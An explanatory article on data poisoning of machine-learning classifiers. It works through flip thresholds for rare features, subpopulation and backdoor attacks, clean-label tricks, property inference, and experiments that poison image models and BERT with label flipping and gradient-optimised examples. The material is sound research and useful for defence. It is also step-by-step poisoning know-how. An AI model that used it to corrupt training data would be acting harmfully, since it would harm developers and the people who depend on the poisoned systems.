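# Data poisoning attacks on rare features and their label correlations

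## Poisoned training data and the attacker's aims

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds corrupted examples to the data, the developer unknowingly trains a model on them, and the model then makes mistakes or reveals information in a way that suits the attacker. The first known cases come from computer security and include a 2006 attack on a program that generated signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes both. Poisoning changes the model itself, whereas an adversarial input is a single input disguised so that a sound model makes a mistake on it. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) classifies adversarial inputs separately from poisoning.

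An attacker can poison a model's training data so that the model learns a false association between a rare feature and a label. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who wants a spam filter to treat every email containing the word "security" as spam. If few genuine emails contain the word, few training examples contradict the association, and the filter handles other mail much as before.

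### How a spam filter learns

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 100,000 clean emails, meaning emails that no attacker has supplied. Each email is labelled "spam" or "legitimate". The learning algorithm adjusts the filter's internal settings to minimize the average loss over the whole set, where the loss is a quantity that grows as the filter's answers depart from the labels. Learning from labelled examples to choose among a fixed list of labels is called supervised classification, and the resulting filter is a classifier. The company then tests the filter on emails not used in training. The filter's clean accuracy is the share of test emails, unaltered by any attacker, that it sorts correctly.

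A property *f* is any yes-or-no attribute of an email. For example, *f*(*x*) = 1 if email *x* contains the word "security", and 0 if it does not. The developer need not have recorded the property. One property that Chase and colleagues study is negative sentiment, which is not given to the filter separately but can be computed from the words. The prevalence *t* of a property is the share of clean emails that have it. If 1,000 of the 100,000 emails contain "security", then *t* = 0.01. The absence of the word is also a property, the complement 1 − *f*, with a prevalence of 0.99.

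Suppose also that 80% of all the emails are legitimate, as are 80% of the 1,000 that contain the word "security". Then the word on its own carries no information about the label. The attacker wants to create a label correlation, a statistical link between the word and the label "spam", where the clean data have none.

Even a perfect learner would make some errors. Two senders can write the identical sentence about an attached invoice, one of them honestly, and if 70% of the emails with exactly that text are legitimate, the best available answer is "legitimate", at the price of being wrong 30% of the time. A classifier that gives every input its most probable label in this way is the Bayes-optimal classifier:

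$$h^*(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Pr[Y = y \mid X = x]$$

Here 1 stands for spam and 0 for legitimate. The error rate that remains is the Bayes error, the lowest possible for any classifier that sees only the email. Real training algorithms fall short of this ideal, though Chase and colleagues point out that the good ones are designed to come close. This is a problem under poisoning because the Bayes-optimal answer depends only on the mix of examples. If an attacker shifts the mix until most copies of the invoice email are labeled "spam", then "spam" becomes the optimal answer for the poisoned data, and a better learning algorithm would follow the shift more closely.

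### Who can add examples, and what they know

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, attribute developers' use of unvetted data to the scale of modern training and the difficulty of establishing trust. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite two examples of such data. OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Google has trained word-prediction models on data from Android phones. They observe that a handful of Reddit accounts or phones would be enough to get data into the training sets.

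Users also supply training data after a system's release if the developer keeps retraining it on their input. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. They also report that someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and caused the service to misclassify that family.

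A third way to poison training data is to contribute to a dataset that several organisations pool. Chase and colleagues imagine several small companies that combine their emails to train a spam filter, and one of the companies contributes poisoned emails. Cryptographic methods can keep each company's data secret from the others, but they offer no practical way to check that the data is correct.

In all these settings the attacker adds *m* examples to *n* clean ones, and the developer trains on the union. The poisoning rate *p* is the attacker's share of the final set, *m*/(*n* + *m*). A thousand bad emails on top of the 100,000 clean ones make *p* just under 1%. The attacker does not delete or edit anyone else's emails and does not touch the training code. (Outsiders sometimes do control more than this. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than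 100 papers, include the case of a customer who hands the whole training process to an untrustworthy contractor.)

Usually the attacker cannot see the clean data either. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the exact training examples nor the trained model's parameters, but has a separate set of examples from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a comparable model on it. In most of their experiments, the attacker also knows what type of model the developer uses. Chase and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker can gather sample emails with and without the property and knows the training algorithm, as a partner in a joint project would.

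These requirements are modest for a spam filter, since anyone can collect emails, but they would be harder to meet for, say, hospital records. Some research instead assumes a "white-box" setting, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the data and the model. Cinà and colleagues concede that this assumption does not always match practice, but defend it as a worst case for testing defences. A blind attacker is provably weaker, as Chase and colleagues note, so a successful blind attack is better evidence of the danger outside the laboratory.

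Attackers also differ in whether they can alter the inputs that the trained model will receive. A spammer writes the spam and can put any word into it, but someone who wants to stop other people's mail from arriving cannot control what those people write.

### Four kinds of attack

The main kinds of poisoning differ in how often the targeted inputs occur in clean data and in whether the attacker must alter test inputs for the attack to take effect.

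| Attack | How often targeted inputs occur in clean data | Must the attacker alter test inputs? | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Every input is a target | No | The filter sorts mail so badly that users switch it off |
| Single-target | One input, or a few chosen in advance | No | One particular message never reaches its recipient |
| Subpopulation | With prevalence *t*, which may be small or large | No | Emails that mention "security" go to the spam folder |
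| Trigger (backdoor) | Almost never, until the attacker plants the trigger | Yes | Spam that contains an odd string of characters reaches the inbox |

The 2008 attack on spam filters was an availability attack. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the statistical filter SpamBayes useless. The adversary sent spam filled with words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as suspicious. Jagielski and colleagues state that availability attacks generally need a larger part of the training data, such as 10% or 20%, so the amount evidently depends a good deal on the model under attack. The developer's routine accuracy checks will usually reveal an availability attack.

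Nelson and colleagues also devised focused attacks that kept a victim from receiving a specific email. These attacks have a single target and don't affect overall accuracy, but the attacker has to know the target before training begins.

A subpopulation is a natural group of inputs that share a property or are similar by some measure. Jagielski and colleagues introduced the attack on such groups and describe it as lying between single-target and availability attacks. The attacker chooses a filter function, equivalent to the property *f*, that returns 1 for members of the group and 0 for all other inputs. The attack is single-target if the function selects one email and an availability attack if it selects all of them. A group between these extremes includes emails that nobody has written yet, and the attacker wants the error to extend to those as well.

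BadNets brought trigger attacks to modern neural networks in 2017, and Vassilev and colleagues count it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Its designers pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabeled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and afterwards assigned any image with the patch to that class. In Vassilev and colleagues' classification, only backdoor attacks require control over both training and test data.

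Subpopulation attacks and trigger attacks are less distinct than they appear in the table. A spammer could submit emails containing "security" labeled as "legitimate", then include the word in all later spam. A saboteur could submit emails containing the same word labeled as "spam" and wait for other people to use it. Both insert a correlation between one word and one label, but they differ in who supplies the word afterwards.

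Training depends more on what the clean data contain. Hong and colleagues distinguish feature collision, where poisoned examples conflict with what the model would learn from similar clean ones, from feature insertion, where the model learns a link for which the clean data provide no evidence either way. Poisoning with a nonsense string that never appears in the clean data is pure insertion. If the attacker uses the word "security" instead, the 800 legitimate emails that contain it partly counteract the poisoning, though far less than clean emails would for a word like "the".

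### Target damage and collateral damage

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has two aims at once, to spoil the filter's answers on the chosen emails and to leave the others as they were. Jagielski and colleagues measure each separately. Let $h_{\text{clean}}$ be the classifier that the algorithm produces from the clean data, and $h_{\text{pois}}$ the one it produces from the clean and poisoned data together. Then

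$$\text{Target} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h_{\text{pois}}(x) \neq y\} - \mathbf{1}\{h_{\text{clean}}(x) \neq y\} \,\big|\, f(x) = 1\big]$$

$$\text{Collateral} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h_{\text{pois}}(x) \neq y\} - \mathbf{1}\{h_{\text{clean}}(x) \neq y\} \,\big|\, f(x) = 0\big]$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over emails from the clean distribution. Target damage is the increase in the error rate among emails with the property, and collateral damage is the increase among emails without it. Jagielski and colleagues estimate both on test examples that neither the attacker nor the learning algorithm has seen. A model that had only memorised the poisoned examples would therefore show little target damage.

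Suppose that the clean filter gets 5% of the "security" emails wrong, and that the poisoned filter marks all of them as spam. It is now wrong about the 80% that are legitimate, so the target damage is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If nothing else changes, the collateral damage is zero. The overall rise in error weights the two by prevalence:

$$t \cdot \text{Target} + (1 - t) \cdot \text{Collateral} = 0.01 \times 0.75 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.0075$$

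A filter with a clean accuracy of 97% drops to 96.25%, which a developer could easily attribute to chance or a slightly different batch of mail. Collateral damage would reveal the attack, since raising the error rate on all other emails by only 0.8 percentage points would reduce overall accuracy more than losing every "security" email.

The definitions need a small adjustment for attacks that plant a trigger, because the targeted inputs hardly exist in the clean distribution. Jagielski and colleagues define the target distribution as ordinary inputs with the trigger added, and count all ordinary inputs as collateral. The collateral damage of a trigger attack is then the loss of clean accuracy.

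### Wrong labels and clean labels

So far the attacker has chosen both the email and its label. Label flipping, the simplest way to poison a classifier, means giving existing examples the wrong label. It requires a developer who trusts contributors' labels, as happens to some extent when a filter learns from a "report spam" button.

Attackers often cannot choose the labels on the data they poison. When someone submits a program to a malware database, for example, antivirus software labels it as malicious or benign. Attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label poisoning. In the image attacks that Cinà and colleagues describe, the attacker changes a picture so slightly that a human labeller still gives it the right label, but the change misleads the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with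 changed labels, but are based on more realistic assumptions about the attacker.

With text, attackers can use a cruder method that doesn't require them to change any labels. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the sender mails legitimate-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The mail system labels them spam because of the address, and the filter then trains on their ordinary words. It is debatable whether the labels are wrong, since the messages did come from a spammer, and a reviewer who checked them against the blacklist would find nothing to correct. An attacker could use the same method to make the filter associate the word "security" with spam.

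### Errors as an end and as a means

In every case above, the attacker gains from the filter's mistakes, but Chase and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to learn about other people's data. In their example of a pooled spam filter, one company wants to know how much of its competitors' email is negative in tone, which might reveal a bad quarter before the financial results are published. Learning a statistic of the training set by querying the trained model is called property inference. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a privacy attack, alongside attacks that try to recover individual records.

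Poisoning helps because it has less effect when more of the clean examples have the property. The company submits emails that have the property, all with the same label. This changes the filter's answers on borderline emails if the property is rare in the other companies' mail, but not if it is common. The company then sends borderline emails to the finished filter, sees only "spam" or "legitimate" for each, and uses the pattern of answers to infer which of two candidate values for the property's prevalence is more likely. Cinà and colleagues left privacy out of their overview of poisoning because, to their knowledge, nobody had yet considered such an attack, although Chase and colleagues had described theirs the year before.

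## Why a rare feature is cheap to corrupt

The effect of poisoning depends on how common a property is, because clean examples with the same property counteract the poisoned ones. Chase and colleagues calculate this effect in Claim 12 of their paper. Their attacker samples emails with the property *f* from the natural distribution, labels them all 1 (spam), and adds them to the training set so that they make up a share *p* of the final set.

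### The flip threshold

Take an email *x* that has the property, and let *q* be the probability that a clean email with exactly this text is spam. A copy of *x* in the final training set came either from the attacker or from the clean data. All of the attacker's emails have the property, compared with a share *t* of the clean ones, so *x* is 1/*t* times as frequent among the attacker's emails as among the clean ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given copy came from the attacker is

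$$\frac{p}{p + t(1-p)}$$

All of the attacker's copies carry the label "spam", and a clean copy carries it with probability *q*. Write $\tilde{Y}$ for the label in the poisoned set. Averaging over the two origins gives

$$\Pr[\tilde{Y} = 1 \mid x] = \frac{p + t(1-p)\,q}{p + t(1-p)}$$

The attacker supplies no emails without the property, so for those the probabilities stay as they were.

A Bayes-optimal classifier answers "spam" once this fraction exceeds 1/2. Multiplying out turns that condition into

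$$\frac{p}{1-p} > t\,(1 - 2q)$$

The left side equals *m*/*n*, the number of poisoned emails per clean one. On the right, 1 − 2*q* is the signed certainty of *x*, a term from Chase and colleagues. It is 1 if emails like *x* are always legitimate, 0 if both labels are equally likely, and negative if spam is already more likely. When *q* is the same for every email with the property, the attacker needs more poisoned emails than the group's surplus of legitimate emails over spam.

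Chase and colleagues give no figures for the word "security", so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the word is rarer than in the earlier example and occurs in only 100 of the 100,000 clean emails. Ten of the 100 are spam, and nothing else in the text distinguishes those ten. A filter trained on the clean emails lets all 100 through, which is correct for 90. The attacker then adds 81 emails that contain the word, all labelled "spam", so the training data has 91 spam emails with the word and 90 legitimate ones. The filter now fits that data best by labelling the whole group "spam", which is correct for only 10 of the original 100. Clean accuracy falls by 80 emails in 100,000, or 0.08 percentage points.

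If 50,000 emails contain the word and 5,000 of those are spam, legitimate emails lead by 40,000. The attacker needs 40,001 poisoned emails, about 29% of the final training set, and success costs the filter 40 points of accuracy. Nobody would keep using it. (When nearly all emails have a property, the attacker can target its absence instead.)

### Poison and damage in equal amounts

In both versions of the example, the number of poisoned emails equals the number of extra mistakes, apart from the one email that breaks the tie. The flip takes *t*(1 − 2*q*) poisoned emails per clean email. It lowers the filter's accuracy on the group from 1 − *q* to *q*, a loss of *t*(1 − 2*q*) across all mail.

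Corrupting a rare property takes few poisoned emails, because few emails have the property, and it leaves accuracy nearly unchanged. The equality shows that these two attractions are one advantage, since the same small number measures both. It also shows that rarity does not increase the damage per poisoned email. An attacker who targeted 500 different words, each in its own separate set of 100 emails, would need 40,500 poisoned emails to lower accuracy by 40 points, slightly more than for the one common word.

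The equality holds only if *q* is the same across the group. Suppose instead that the 100 "security" emails consist of 50 newsletters, 10 of them spam, and 50 internal memos, all legitimate. An attacker who copies the natural mix needs 61 poisoned emails to flip the newsletters and 101 in total to flip the memos as well, for a total loss of 80. If the attacker can tell the two kinds apart, 31 newsletters and 51 memos are enough, so 82 poisoned emails cause the same loss, or roughly one per unit of loss.

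If the learner simply picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on its training set, an attacker who adds *m* poisoned emails can cause at most *m* more mistakes on the clean emails than the best rule for the clean data would make, however cleverly the poison is chosen. Suppose that best rule makes *k* mistakes on the clean emails. It then makes at most *k* + *m* on the whole training set. The learner's rule makes no more than that in total, so it makes at most *k* + *m* mistakes on the clean emails. The same limit holds approximately for new emails if the training set is large enough for the learner's mistakes on it to be representative.

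*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents a matching result in the other direction, a theorem by Kearns and Li about malicious noise, in which an adversary writes a random share *p* of the training examples. The proof corrupts a rare input. It uses two inputs, *u*, which makes up a share 1 − *ε* of the clean data, and *v*, which makes up the small remainder *ε*. Two candidate rules agree on *u* and disagree on *v*. The adversary writes only copies of *v* with the wrong label. Once *p* reaches *ε*/(1 + *ε*), both labels for *v* are equally common, the data look the same whichever rule is true, and no learner can guarantee an error rate below *ε*. At that share, *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *ε*, which is the flip threshold for a property with prevalence *ε* and *q* = 0. The theorem covers every learning algorithm, whereas Claim 12 has consequences only for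 those close to Bayes-optimal.

A learner can limit the damage by randomizing its predictions. If "security" emails appear with both labels equally often, a filter that picks a label at random for each one is wrong about half the time, while a filter that always gives the same label may be wrong on nearly all of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that this advantage holds in general. Under malicious noise, the lowest error that a fixed rule can guarantee is about *p*/(1 − *p*), and a randomized rule can halve that with a training set of reasonable size. No randomized rule can guarantee a lower error, so randomness reduces the damage from the attack without preventing it.

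### When learners do not follow the frequencies

The argument that a rare feature is easy to corrupt has four premises: the learner follows the label frequencies for each kind of input, it can treat inputs with the feature separately from the rest, the feature is as common in use as in the training data, and an average over all inputs is the right measure of quality. Each premise can be false, and sometimes that helps the attacker.

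Chase and colleagues require only that the learner's error rate be within some small *ε* of the Bayes error. When the property is rare, the attack can fail against such a learner. A filter unaffected by the 81 poisoned emails makes only one more training mistake than a filter that fits them. An algorithm within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum could remain unaffected until there were 181 poisoned emails. Their theorem on property inference therefore requires that the poisoning affect a large enough share of inputs, relative to *ε*. If the property is too rare, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack will work, although it may.

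Large neural networks depart from the premise in another way. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. The experimenters reduced the labels to "animal" and "object", changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 30%, and trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. The network then labeled about 30% of new cats "object", whereas a Bayes-optimal classifier would have labeled them all "animal", because 70% of the training cats still had that label.

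If a network used as a spam filter treated added emails in the same way, there would be no threshold to cross. Twenty poisoned emails, too few to change the Bayes-optimal answer, would still raise the share of "security" emails marked as spam from 10% to 25%. Eighty-one, enough to change that answer, would raise the share only to about half, and the attacker would need 800 to bring it to 90%.

The SpamBayes filter gives each word its own score between 0 and 1, based on how frequently the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. In the example with 100 "security" emails, if 20% of all unpoisoned mail is spam, 81 poisoned emails raise the word's score from 0.31 to 0.80. These figures leave out a correction that pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. The filter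 then combines the scores of up to 150 words in the message and by default labels it spam only if the result exceeds 0.9. An email that mentions "security" once, among words common in legitimate mail, may well get through.

The same design makes SpamBayes far more vulnerable to an attacker who doesn't care about being noticed. SpamBayes doesn't minimize training mistakes, so the limit of *m* extra mistakes does not apply. In one version of the 2008 availability attack by Nelson and colleagues, each poisoned email contained 90,000 common words, and poisoning 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Half of the mail in that test was legitimate, so overall accuracy fell by around 18 percentage points, whereas a filter that minimized training mistakes would have lost about one.

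### When the learner cannot separate the group

Claim 12 treats each email separately, but real filters generalize across emails through shared features. Many text classifiers, for example, reduce words to their stems, so "security" and "securities" both become "secur". If the company from the example also receives 5,000 legitimate emails about securities trading, the attacker has to outnumber all the legitimate emails with that stem, because the filter cannot distinguish the two words. That takes 5,081 poisoned emails instead of 81, and the flip lowers accuracy by 5.08 points, nearly all of it from misclassified emails about securities trading.

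A linear model has difficulty linking a label to a property spread over many words, even when its input includes every word. It adds up one weight per word, so it can flag emails containing "security" by raising a single weight. To flag emails with negative sentiment, it would have to raise the weights of words like "problem", "delay" and "sorry", which also appear in many other emails. The clean emails that contain those words push the weights back down.

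*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) tests attacks on linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with one straight boundary. The attacks targeted thousands of groups in artificial two-dimensional data and in the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. For each group, the paper measures the smallest amount of poison, relative to the clean data, that made the model misclassify half of the group. Group size alone had no significant correlation with that amount.

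A quantity they call the loss difference did correlate with the amount of poison needed. It is the difference in loss on the clean data between the clean model and a model that gets the group wrong but otherwise fits that data as well as possible. A small difference means that the model can change its answers for the group without changing much else, as the premise of separate treatment requires. In one artificial dataset with well-separated classes, the four groups they illustrate needed from just over 5% to just under 36% as much poison as clean data. An average group in that experiment held at most about 6% of the points, so a model able to treat each group separately should have been corrupted by roughly that much poison.

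The census results show how hard it is to predict from a group's description how much poison an attack needs. Two groups of women in clerical jobs, similar in size and both perfectly classified by the clean model, differed only in recorded relationship status. One needed poison equal to 7% of the clean data and the other 2%. The results fit the part of the formula that concerns *q* a little better. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, Rose and colleagues found attacks easier where more of the people with the same characteristics already had the label that the attacker wanted. But groups that were alike in this respect still varied widely in how much poison they needed.

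These results are consistent with the claim that rarity makes a property easy to corrupt, because Claim 12 compares properties that differ only in prevalence, and groups in real data seldom do. But they mean that when the model is linear, an attacker or defender who knows only a property's prevalence knows little about how easy it is to corrupt.

More flexible models come closer to meeting the premise. *Fragile Giants* (2024) tests several kinds of model with label-flipping attacks scaled to the size of the group. Simple models were less affected, while a two-layer neural network with 300 nodes changed its decision boundary to fit the poisoned group. The cat experiment also supports this, because the errors stayed among the cats even though no label identified which animals were cats. Flexibility helps the attacker here because a model with enough capacity to learn real exceptions can also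 learn false ones.

### When prevalence changes or averages mislead

The number of poisoned emails needed depends on how common the word is in the training data, but the damage depends on how common it is when people use the filter. Suppose the company has a break-in some months after training, and for a few weeks 10% of its mail contains "security". If nine in ten of those emails are still legitimate, the 81 poisoned emails lower accuracy by 8 points instead of 0.08. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) uses the term "subpopulation shift" for changes where the groups stay the same but their proportions change. Such a shift can also work against the attacker, who gains nothing if people stop using the word.

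Researchers who study such shifts often judge a model by its worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group. By this measure the attack on "security" does severe damage, because it raises the error rate among emails containing the word from 10% to 90%. The average error over all mail barely changes, and a test set of 1,000 emails would contain about one with the word. However, worst-group error covers only the groups the developer lists, and the attacker can choose a property that is not on the list.

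Overall accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, false positives and missed positives. Chase and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 0 to 20% and tracked precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). Precision tended to fall slowly while recall tended to rise, because all the poisoned records had label 1 and the models gave that answer more often. They conclude only that it is "somewhat true" that the attack preserves quality. The properties they tested covered between 5% and 70% of the records, so some visible damage is unsurprising. When a spam filter loses precision, it blocks more legitimate mail, which most users mind more than an extra advertisement, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would underrate the harm.

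### A ceiling on total harm

If all four premises hold, the attacker cannot do large damage and stay hidden. Total harm is at most *t*(1 − 2*q*), which never exceeds the feature's prevalence. A false rule about a word in 0.1% of emails can spoil at most 0.1% of the filter's answers, however much poison the attacker adds. The attack is hard to see and does little damage overall because few emails contain the word.

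A natural rare property is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who wants to ruin the filter, but it makes sense when a few inputs matter far more than the rest. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees, so the filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam. Losing one email from an inbox of 5,000 barely changes the filter's accuracy, but it could decide who gets the contract. In a test with 20 target emails and 300 attack emails, an attacker who had guessed 30% of the words in the target changed its classification in 60% of cases.

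The ceiling also no longer applies when the attacker can make the property appear. Suppose a word occurs in 100 clean emails, 90 of them spam. By the same count as before, 81 poisoned emails labelled "legitimate" are enough to flip the rule. If the filter relies on that word, the spammer can then put it in every message. Where spam makes up 20% of all mail, this could lower the filter's accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, about 250 times the loss from the same number of poisoned emails against "security". A word that never occurs in clean mail would take even fewer poisoned emails, since *t* is then zero and so is the threshold.

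## Causing errors in a natural group

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker can make real models fail on one natural group of inputs. The attacker chooses a group, collects examples of it, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

Each experiment splits a public dataset into three parts that share no examples. The model trains on the first part. The attacker sees only the second part and uses it to choose the group and make the poisoned examples. The third part provides the test inputs for measuring target and collateral damage.

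### Two ways to choose a group

With the first method, FeatureMatch, the attacker selects a group by its annotations, which are recorded attributes such as a person's age band or whether an email contains the word "security". Jagielski and colleagues used FeatureMatch on the Adult census data, with groups defined by combinations of education, race and gender, and on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs annotated with age, race and gender. The UTKFace model predicts gender from the pixels, without the age or race annotations. Yet poisoned photographs of people of one race and age band raised its error on new photographs of similar people, which suggests that the model had learned to distinguish race and age without being trained to.

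ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker first trains a neural network on the second part of the dataset. Each layer of the network turns an input into a list of numbers, and inputs that the network processes similarly get similar lists. For each input, the attacker takes the list from one of the last layers and compresses it to ten numbers with a standard statistical method. The k-means algorithm then sorts the inputs into a chosen number of clusters around central points, and the attacker picks one cluster as the target. An input belongs to the target group if the centre of that cluster is the nearest one.

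The clusters have no names, although some are recognisable, such as a UTKFace cluster that consisted mostly of older white men. The attack depends on the model treating a cluster's members as similar. On CIFAR-10, target damage in the five most damaged groups averaged 18.7 percentage points with clusters of raw pixels and 32.7 with clusters from the network's last layer. This fits the condition that the model must be able to treat the group separately, since a late layer brings together inputs that the model can relabel as a unit. Varying the number of clusters between 50 and 400 made little difference.

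### How much poison the attacker adds

The attacker draws members of the group from the second part of the dataset and gives them all the same wrong label. The attacker chooses the label that gives the highest loss, which is the one the model is least likely to predict.

Jagielski and colleagues set the amount of poison by a ratio, α, which is the number of poisoned examples the attacker adds divided by the number of clean examples the group has in the training set. With α = 2, for example, the attacker adds two poisoned examples for every clean one in the group.

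If all members of a group have the same correct label, the flip threshold is α = 1, but the neural networks' predictions changed more gradually. At α = 0.5, the error in one CIFAR-10 group had already risen by 43 percentage points, and even at α = 2, no group fell to zero accuracy.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments cover census records, images and text. For the Adult census data, Jagielski and colleagues trained a small network with a single hidden layer of ten units. For CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images, they trained a small network from scratch and also adapted VGG-16, a much larger network already trained to classify photographs. For UTKFace, with 7,000 training images, they retrained either the last layer of VGG-16 or all 134 million of its parameters. For IMDB, with 12,500 training reviews, they retrained part or all of the language model BERT to tell positive film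 reviews from negative ones.

The table shows the target damage in percentage points for ClusterMatch with flipped labels and α = 1.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Most damaged group | Mean of worst 5 | Mean of worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, small network | 83.7% | 37.5 | 34.3 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 34.8 | 32.7 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers | 86.3% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 |
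| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer | 84.6% | 22.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers | 96.3% | 50.0 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| IMDB, BERT, last layers | 88.9% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers | 91.3% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 8.0 |

The best-known results are for the most damaged group in each dataset. In CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images (0.5% of the final training set) raised that group's error by 74 percentage points. In UTKFace, 29 poisoned photographs (0.4%) raised the error by 50 points.

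Models with more retrained parameters suffered more damage, although they were more accurate on clean data. The film reviews were the hardest to attack. The fully retrained BERT lost much accuracy only with α = 2: 50.6 points in the most damaged group, 30.3 on average in the worst five and 20.6 in the worst ten.

### How far the worst cases are typical

All three damage columns describe groups that Jagielski and colleagues selected after the attack because the damage to them was greatest. The image and census data had 100 clusters each, so even the last column covers only the worst tenth, and the average over all clusters must be lower. For IMDB, they attacked only a sample of the clusters to save computing time. The figures are suitable for judging what a well-informed attacker could do, since such an attacker would also choose a weak group. But a developer can't use them to estimate the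 damage to a group that an attacker picks for other reasons.

Chance also affects these figures, because Jagielski and colleagues ranked the groups by damage on the same test inputs they used to measure it. A UTKFace group with 29 training photographs has about 25 test photographs. With so few, an error rate of 50% is typically uncertain by about ten points, and the highest of 100 uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. Some results look like this kind of noise. For example, when the attacker doubled the poison from α = 1 to α = 2, the damage in the worst UTKFace group fell from 50.0 to 45.5 points. The researchers attribute such reversals to unpredictability in neural network training, and small test groups probably add to them.

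An attacker who wants to harm particular people has to use FeatureMatch, which was usually weaker than ClusterMatch. On UTKFace with only the last layer retrained and α = 2, FeatureMatch caused 40.0 points of damage in the worst group and an average of 14.4 in the worst ten, compared with 55.6 and 29.4 for ClusterMatch. On the Adult data, FeatureMatch still lowered the model's accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

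The strongest results also depend on knowing the developer's type of model, apparently because a cluster that forms a natural group for one network is less of a group for another. When the attacker formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, ResNet-50, the average damage to VGG-16 in the worst five groups was about 16 points instead of 62, and adding more poison didn't increase it.

Some of the attacked models made more extra errors outside the target group than inside it, because far more inputs lie outside. For the fully retrained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the error outside the target group (the collateral damage) rose by 1.3 points on average in the attacks on the worst five groups. Those groups made up only about 0.7% of the images, so the 62-point loss inside them lowered overall accuracy by about 0.45 points. There were roughly three times as many extra errors outside the groups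 as inside. For the fully retrained UTKFace model, with 2.9 points of collateral damage, the ratio was about fourteen to one. Part of the collateral damage is probably ordinary variation between training runs, since one of the IMDB models got slightly better outside the target groups. Still, the attacks were less precise than the Bayes-optimal calculation predicts.

### Optimising the poisoned examples

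Label flipping changes only the labels of the group's examples. An attacker who can also alter the inputs may do more damage with each example, but needs to know how a small change to a training image would affect the trained model. Retraining the model to test every candidate change would take far too long.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted for this purpose in 2017, estimate how changing a training image would affect the model, without retraining it. The attacker starts from a model trained on clean data and approximates its loss near the current parameters with a quadratic function. The function's curvature indicates how far the parameters would move if a training image changed slightly, and hence how much the error on the target group would grow. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, then repeats the calculation. Calculating the curvature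 takes a lot of computation because it involves every pair of parameters.

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a cheaper method that ignores curvature and considers a single training step. Let *L*<sub>target</sub> be the loss on sample members of the group when they carry the attacker's wrong label, and *L*<sub>poison</sub> the loss on the poisoned examples. The attacker wants *L*<sub>target</sub> to fall, because the model then accepts the wrong label for the group. A training step of size *η* on the poisoned examples changes it by approximately

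$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx -\eta \; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{target}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}$$

where the gradients ∇ are taken with respect to the model's parameters *θ*. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels to make the product of the two gradients as large as possible. The poisoned examples then push the parameters in the same direction as direct training on the wrong answers would.

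On ten UTKFace groups, with only the last layer retrained and α = 1, label flipping caused an average of 8.4 points of damage, the gradient method 15.5 and influence functions 38.6. The gradient method took about 40 seconds per attack and influence functions 5.4 hours. With all layers retrained, the gradient method caused less damage than label flipping, 18.2 points compared with 23.5, and influence functions would have taken more than a day per attack. The approximations are accurate only near the model's clean parameters, and a large network can move far from there during retraining. The 74-point and 50-point results came from plain label flipping.

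Both methods need inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixels can but words and job categories cannot. They also need a model with usable gradients. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) proposes an attack that also works on models without them. Its aim is slightly different: to make a model treat demographic groups less equally while changing overall accuracy as little as possible.

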